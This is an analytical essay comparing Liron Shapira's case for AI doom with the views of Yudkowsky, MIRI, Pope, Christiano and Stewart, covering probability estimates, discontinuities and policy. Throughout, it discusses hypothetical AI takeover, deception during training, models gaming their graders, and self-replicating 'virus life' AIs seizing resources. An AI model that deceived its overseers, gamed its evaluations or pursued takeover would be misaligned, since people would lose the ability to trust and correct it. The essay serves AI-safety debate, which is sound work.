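Today's AI stalls and waits for the next instruction, and nobody can simply tell it to make a billion dollars and manage the people involved. Shapira expects that at some point developers will have patched or redesigned AI enough for it to steer outcomes from start to finish better than a human brain can. Then "something will snap discontinuously", and AI will stop being reliably helpful. He acknowledged that this is counterintuitive, because he is predicting a break in a trend that has looked good so far.

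He offers no mechanism for the break. A sudden jump in what AI can do is easy to confuse with a change in its situation, from being unable to overpower people to being able to, which can happen even if its abilities grow smoothly. MIRI's version needs only the change in situation. Yudkowsky complains that critics misrepresent the premise as a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, and he insists that a gradual process can still be fatal.

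Shapira could therefore give up the jump in ability and keep the premise, but he would then have to deal with the warnings that gradual progress might bring. A commenter on the same post quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are competent enough to succeed, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem.

Shapira also disagreed about jumps with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, throughout their 2023 debate. Pope said that alignment was "basically solved". He credited the imitation of human examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the highly rated kinds. He did not mean that the methods of 2023 would work unchanged on a superintelligence. A 1960s car suspension would fail on a modern sports car, he said, but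 engineers know how to make suspensions and improve them along with the cars.

Pope's main reason was that an AI's abilities stay close to its training data, so they would not get far ahead of the feedback. He argued that a model good at bioengineering must have learned from examples that separate good work from bad, and that people should be able to understand at least some of those labels. Shapira replied that evolution trained beavers to build dams, but humans reached the moon by reasoning, without having been trained to fly there.

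Pope argued that human abilities shot up, compared with what evolution alone had achieved, because humans found a way to pass on what they learned. When a beaver dies, almost everything it learned dies with it. AI training does not throw away its progress in this way, so Pope did not expect a similar jump. This is a strong answer to the analogy because it gives a cause for the human jump and explains why that cause is missing in AI training. It does not rule out a jump for some other reason, and Pope admitted to being unsure how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its data.

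Shapira asked several times whether RLHF would work on a general optimiser if one existed. Pope thought the premise was too vague for him to answer, but he expected current techniques to work well enough to avoid human extinction when applied to the superintelligences people would probably build. Shapira said that without his premise alignment would seem "a whole lot easier". At the end he said he had updated his view slightly, because Pope had made it a little less impossible to imagine a future in which people don't die.

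In the questions afterwards, Pope added that an overseer can be less intelligent than what it oversees. He gave the example of the human brain, where a simple system hands out rewards, a much more intelligent one learns from them, and the two mostly stay aligned. Shapira answered that this works because the simple system usually gets another chance to intervene. This reply applies the argument about the first critical try, and it is his best in the debate because it does not depend on a sudden jump in ability.

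### What would count as good news

In 2023 Shapira also said he would make only small updates toward optimism until AI beat humans at general goals without a foom, a very fast rise in ability driven by AI improving itself. This rule is reasonable for someone who believes in the discontinuity, because the decisive evidence would come only after it. But the rule is a poor guide to policy, since that evidence would arrive too late to help people decide whether to build such an AI.

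Success in a single field would not meet the condition. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could far surpass humans in mathematics without having goals about the outside world. Ngo thought it could. Yudkowsky accepted that a system with many shallow patterns might prove one very hard theorem, but he was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level. If Ngo is right, people should expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics without taking over, and that outcome would be weak evidence about how an AI that pursues general goals would behave.

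Shapira said in mid-2026 that AI had not yet crossed his threshold, so by his rule the successes so far justify a series of small updates. These have hardly changed his headline figure, which went from about 50% by 2040 in October 2023 to 50% by 2050 in 2026.

Shapira's rule leaves the big update until after the dangerous moment, so critics can object that his argument can't be tested. Mechanize, an AI start-up, made a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. In a passage reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, it said their book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. The objection is only partly fair to Shapira, because he has said what would reassure him. But the discontinuity has no date and no agreed early signs, so he can always place it just beyond the latest model.

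### Christiano's reply and his warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denied the stronger claim that people can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims. Yudkowsky rejected the stronger claim outright in his 2026 post. The remaining dispute is about whether people can learn enough beforehand.

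Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot in advance. They can study how an AI might fake good behaviour, and AI could speed up alignment research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. Above all, he saw no need for training to survive one drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. This directly challenges Shapira's claim of a discontinuity. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's version of the argument, because even the last small step may give an AI its first real chance to take over.

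The two sides were closer on the exam argument. Christiano agreed that, in a capable enough AI, many different motives would produce good scores in training, since scoring well helps the AI keep its influence. He also expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed about the near future. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is very close to Shapira's analogy of the cheating student.

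In an interview days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, so he, like Shapira, thinks AI has yet to beat people at general goals. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion.

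Christiano still expects people and AIs to learn from each generation, so he has not adopted Yudkowsky's view. But continuous training helps most when people have time to study one system before they build the next. If many small steps happen within a few months, people may learn little more from them than from one large step. Christiano already saw a real chance of this in 2022, when he wrote that AI might transform the world within months of first having a large impact on it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition, in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

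## Where Shapira departs from Yudkowsky and MIRI

Shapira says he agrees with Yudkowsky on almost everything important, but he puts the chance of doom at about 50%, while Yudkowsky writes as if it were nearly certain. Some of their differences are real, but others appear because Shapira is explaining a long argument to a live audience, and those shrink when someone presses him.

### Confidence

In December 2023, Shapira put P(doom) at 50% by 2040 and about 60% by 2060. By mid-2026, he was saying 50% by 2050, including a 10% chance of a foom within a year or two and a 40% chance of disaster from an uncontrollable AI by the early 2030s. He counts the future as doomed if humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value it could have had.

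These numbers are rough, and he often gives a range of 10% to 90%. The range covers very different futures, including one in which the world agrees to stop AI. He told Clarke that he also uses the 50% figure to show how overconfident he finds anyone who says 0.01%, and that he has no real objection to 12%.

The figure of 99.5% for Yudkowsky comes from Theo Jaffee, who interviewed Shapira in 2023. Jaffee gave no source for it, and Yudkowsky attaches no percentage to his book's thesis, so the safest reading of 99.5% is "nearly certain". Shapira took it as the probability if Yudkowsky's model of AI is right, and thought Yudkowsky would also allow a 1% or 2% chance that the whole model is wrong. In a July 2024 post, Shapira called his own 50% "similar to Eliezer's".

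The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. If *w* is the probability that the model is right and *q* is the chance of doom if it is wrong, then

P(doom) = *w* × 99.5% + (1 − *w*) × *q*

With a 2% allowance for error, *w* is 98% and P(doom) is still about 97.5%, even if *q* is zero. If *q* is 10%, *w* has to fall to about 45% to bring P(doom) down to 50%. Shapira's figure would then mean he thinks Yudkowsky's model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, which is a large disagreement for someone who says he accepts the core argument. He partly acknowledged the problem in 2023, when he said he expected to move toward Yudkowsky's view but wasn't comfortable moving all the way yet. He knew that, by rationalist principles, someone who expects to change his mind in one direction should do so at once.

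The sum leaves out one possible explanation, which is that nobody may have built superintelligence by 2050. Yudkowsky predicts what will happen if someone builds it, while Shapira predicts what will happen by that date. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, gave a figure for each question in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an early 2026 conversation with Shapira. His overall P(doom) was 75%, but it rose to over 90% if someone built superintelligence with current methods. He said most of his optimism came from the hope that people won't do that. His numbers imply a chance of at most about 83% that someone will. Shapira replied that his own figure was about 50% "but it's creeping up". He didn't split it into the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance of doom if they do.

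If Shapira shared Stewart's 83%, his 50% would mean about a 60% chance of doom once someone builds a superintelligence. With the same 83%, someone who put that chance at 97.5% would reach an overall estimate of 81%. On these assumptions, delay or a successful halt explains about a third of the gap between 97.5% and 50%, and doubt about the model explains the rest. For delay to explain the whole gap, Shapira would have to see nearly a 50% chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2050. He has not said this, and he is pessimistic about a pause.

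The way Shapira spreads the risk over time also suggests doubt about the model. His estimate rises from 40% by the early 2030s to 50% by 2050, which implies a risk of roughly 1% a year in the later period, compared with about 8% a year before it. Slow progress or a short pause would only delay the danger into the 2040s, so neither explains why the later risk is so low. Doubt about the model would explain it, and Shapira said in 2023 that he would begin to doubt his assumptions if decades passed without a foom. His estimates are too rough to support a much stronger conclusion.

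### Obedient AIs and rival owners

Shapira's third claim at LessOnline, that even aligned superintelligences would reach a lethal balance of power, adds to the argument he took from Yudkowsky. By "aligned" he meant that each AI does what its owner wants. He asked the audience to imagine that everyone has a genie and no owner has a decisive advantage, so they all race for more power. He compared this to a nuclear arms race among fifty countries, none of which knows how many weapons the others have. One is about to finish a missile shield, so its rivals have a last chance to attack. He didn't see how people would survive many rounds of this.

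The first challenger answered that large institutions would always control more computing power than small ones and tend to be more stable, so he expected terrible attacks but not extinction. Shapira then conceded that the danger would disappear if one party with an aligned AI became a singleton, a single power strong enough to stop any rival from arising. He also conceded that it would disappear if several AIs were intelligent enough to foresee how destructive a war would be and negotiate a peace. But he doubted that either would happen in time.

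William, the next challenger, thought a singleton was the likely result. He said two companies were in the lead, with some others about a month behind and more of them three to six months behind. He argued that a godlike AI with a month's lead would foresee the arms race and prevent it, perhaps by melting everyone else's chips, and that Shapira ought to expect this too because he believes in a fast foom. Shapira agreed that he leans toward a fast foom and that things look good if an aligned AI fooms, but replied that his claim had assumed several centres of power from the start.

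Marius objected that someone arguing for doom in three steps has to justify such an assumption. Asked how many powers he had in mind, Shapira said five or more, possibly 5,000. Asked whether a single winner was more likely, he said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way. His best answer was that a one-month lead might not be enough, since rivals who noticed a foom beginning could still sabotage it. That is plausible, but it requires them to notice and act within weeks.

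A couple of weeks later, Shapira told Clarke that he had been "somewhat convinced" that a small number of early superintelligences might cooperate to govern the world peacefully. He said most of the remaining risk he saw was that the first ones wouldn't care what humanity wants. In his April 2026 *Live Q&A*, he had already called misalignment the likelier danger, but also described a fight between owners of "magic wands" as a pretty likely way to die. By late June, he gave that fight much less weight.

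How much the extra premise matters depends on how likely misalignment is. Suppose that the first superintelligences are misaligned with probability *m*, which is fatal, and that aligned ones lead to a lethal conflict with probability *e*. The chance of doom once someone builds them is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*

If *m* is 97.5%, conflict between aligned AIs can add at most 2.5 percentage points. If *m* is 50% and *e* is 40%, it adds 20 points. The premise therefore matters more to Shapira's argument than to Yudkowsky's, because Shapira is less confident about misalignment.

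Yudkowsky worries about the number of parties for a different reason. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, he said that in the best case only a very few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world when someone turns up its intelligence, so one of the early groups would have to use its AI to stop everyone else. His example, which he said was not his actual plan, was melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. William in effect proposed the same solution to Shapira. He thought an aligned AI would probably be able to stop the others, but Yudkowsky expects people to fail to align the AI.

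### Virus life and strange goals

Shapira often describes the long-run outcome of AI in terms of reproduction. At LessOnline, he asked Ishan to imagine predicting life before any existed. In his view, someone could have foreseen that self-copying systems would arise on some planets and spread, but not what they would look like. He expects a superintelligent version, which he calls "virus life", in which programs seize resources, improve themselves and build successors.

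Clarke suggested that AIs might protect people as people protect the spotted owl, by leaving valuable forests unlogged. Shapira allowed that some AIs might want to set aside a couple of planets for humanity, but he thought that unless those AIs took an early lead, they would lose out to AIs that used everything for growth. He borrowed Hanson's term "dream time" for the present, an unusual period in which people have far more resources than they need to reproduce, and he expects competition to end it.

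Yudkowsky and Soares place the problem earlier, in training, as in their sucralose example. In their account, a single AI with a strange and stable goal would be enough to cause disaster, even without a competitor. It might make many copies of itself, but it would want them all to keep its goal and would have good reason to destroy any that began to reproduce for their own sake. MIRI's account therefore doesn't depend on virus life, and an AI of the kind MIRI fears might even prevent it.

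In Shapira's account, things can also go wrong even if training succeeds. In the conversation with Stewart, he imagined a superintelligent Claude that is friendly. Someone asks it for a ten-megabyte script that will grow into an AI as intelligent as Claude, and the script leaves out Claude's values. Or someone asks for help with one file at a time, so Claude never sees what it is building. The argument relies on Shapira's view that an AI's goals are a small, separable part of it.

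Stewart had a reservation, because he expected that a capable enough AI could probably solve the alignment problem itself and would avoid making an offshoot that conflicted with its values. He said the question was what those values really are. This is a strong reply to the script example, because an AI that cared about people and understood software better than anyone should see the danger at least as clearly as Shapira does. It is weaker against the request made one file at a time, and it doesn't cover less capable AIs. It also raises MIRI's concern again, since an AI gets its values from training.

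Shapira's story is weakest where an AI begins to care about replication. At LessOnline he said only that this would happen "for whatever reason". If the reason is training, then virus life is an example of the strange goals MIRI warns about, with reproduction as the goal. If someone told the AI to reproduce, it is misuse. The remaining possibility is evolution, which requires that copies differ from one another, that they pass on their differences, and that nobody can remove them. Living things vary automatically because they copy themselves imperfectly, but computers can make exact copies and check them. A singleton could remove the copies, so a fast foom that produced one would be a problem for virus life, as it is for the warring genies.

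The two accounts also imply different precautions. Better knowledge of what training puts into an AI would help against strange goals, but it wouldn't stop a person from using a well-behaved AI to build a successor without its values. Preventing that would require controlling who can copy and build such systems.

### Simplifying for an audience

When MIRI published the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to summarise it by naming his main idea or key point. He explained that people get stuck in different places, so his arguments vary a great deal depending on whom he is talking to.

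During the April *Live Q&A*, however, a viewer called Shapira's 50% estimate a cop-out and asked for the substantive model behind it. Shapira answered that the model is that "intelligence is freaking powerful", and backed this with his usual comparison between humans and other animals. On its own, this answer supports only the headroom premise, since a very powerful AI whose goals matched people's would be very good for them.

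Shapira gave a fuller answer when a caller, Will Lancer, kept asking questions. Lancer asked why, if companies can use AI to build more capable AI, they can't also use it to improve the AI's values. Shapira answered that an AI can easily test whether it has become more capable, but it gets no signal that its values are wrong. He imagined a child who, because of one flipped sign, likes to help people by day and bite them by night. The child thinks this over and finds nothing to correct. Yudkowsky makes much the same argument in *AGI Ruin*. The slogan is therefore a simplification, because Shapira knows the missing steps and gives them when he has time.

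His treatment of training is harder to explain that way. Lancer had also asked whether the case for doom requires that the preferences an AI picks up while learning to predict text overpower the ones developers add later. Shapira said he wouldn't claim anything so detailed, and that he was talking about any system better than humanity at steering outcomes. He went further with Stewart, acknowledging that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how training could go wrong but saying the core claim is about the kind of work an AI does, because whatever lets it achieve good goals would also let it achieve bad ones.

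The book's prediction depends on what techniques like today's do, but Shapira's claim would apply equally to an AI whose makers understood it perfectly. He still needs the account of training to explain why such an AI would turn against careful owners.

Shapira and Stewart agreed about most of what they discussed, and Shapira placed them both in "the MIRI cluster". They were responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the theory of power-seeking AI assumes a system that pursues one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. Stewart replied that anyone can combine three goals into one by wanting some of each. Shapira added that a chess player who wants checkmate would be happy with any of a vast number of final positions. These replies address the number of goals but not how steadily an AI pursues them. Stewart accepted that minds which often don't bother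 to pursue their goals are possible, but he said companies aren't trying to build them and want something more like a general who has won battles than an actor who has played generals.

Short arguments do better in debates. At LessOnline each claim got fifteen minutes, and challengers had to leave once half the audience raised their flags. The audience voted Ishan off this way just as Shapira was starting to answer his request for evidence. A vivid comparison fits into that time much better than a chain of conditions. Shapira has said that most of his episodes lack nuance because he has to spend them on basics, although his viewing figures show that the audience likes the more detailed ones. Still, Marius needed only a few minutes on the same stage to get Shapira to admit he hadn't considered whether one company would win.

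### Policy

Shapira supports a halt, though he sometimes describes MIRI's demands as milder than they are. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, from June 2026, he welcomed a temporary government ban on one of Anthropic's models. He called the ban a "clown show" but liked the precedent. He said he would probably stop AI development that day, and described Yudkowsky and MIRI's position as getting ready to stop. Yudkowsky had asked for much more in a 2023 article for *TIME*, which Shapira read out in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, his April 2026 debate with the AI engineer John Alioto. In the article, Yudkowsky called for shutting down all large training runs, capping the computing power anyone may use for training, and lowering the cap over time. He also said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and explicitly discussed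 countries "outside the agreement". Shapira presented the airstrikes as ordinary enforcement against countries that break a treaty. When Alioto pointed out that the passage covers countries that never signed, Shapira said he had some sympathy with the objection if the US and China were the only countries that had agreed to the treaty. Two months later, he repeated to Clarke that the airstrikes were for treaty violators.

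MIRI's technical governance team has since drafted a treaty. Stewart told Shapira that proposals for a moratorium focus on computing power because advanced chips are hard to make, so governments can control them. Shapira wants to restrict more than chips, and said in April that he would ban frontier research as well as training and would monitor existing data centres, though he finds monitoring "icky as hell". He believes an ordinary laptop could run a mind smarter than Einstein's. If so, limits on large computers can only buy time while researchers keep finding better algorithms. He accepts that a halt would slow the economy and make it harder to cure cancer, and he isn't optimistic that it would work. Stewart wasn't optimistic about international agreement either, but he thought it was worth pursuing.
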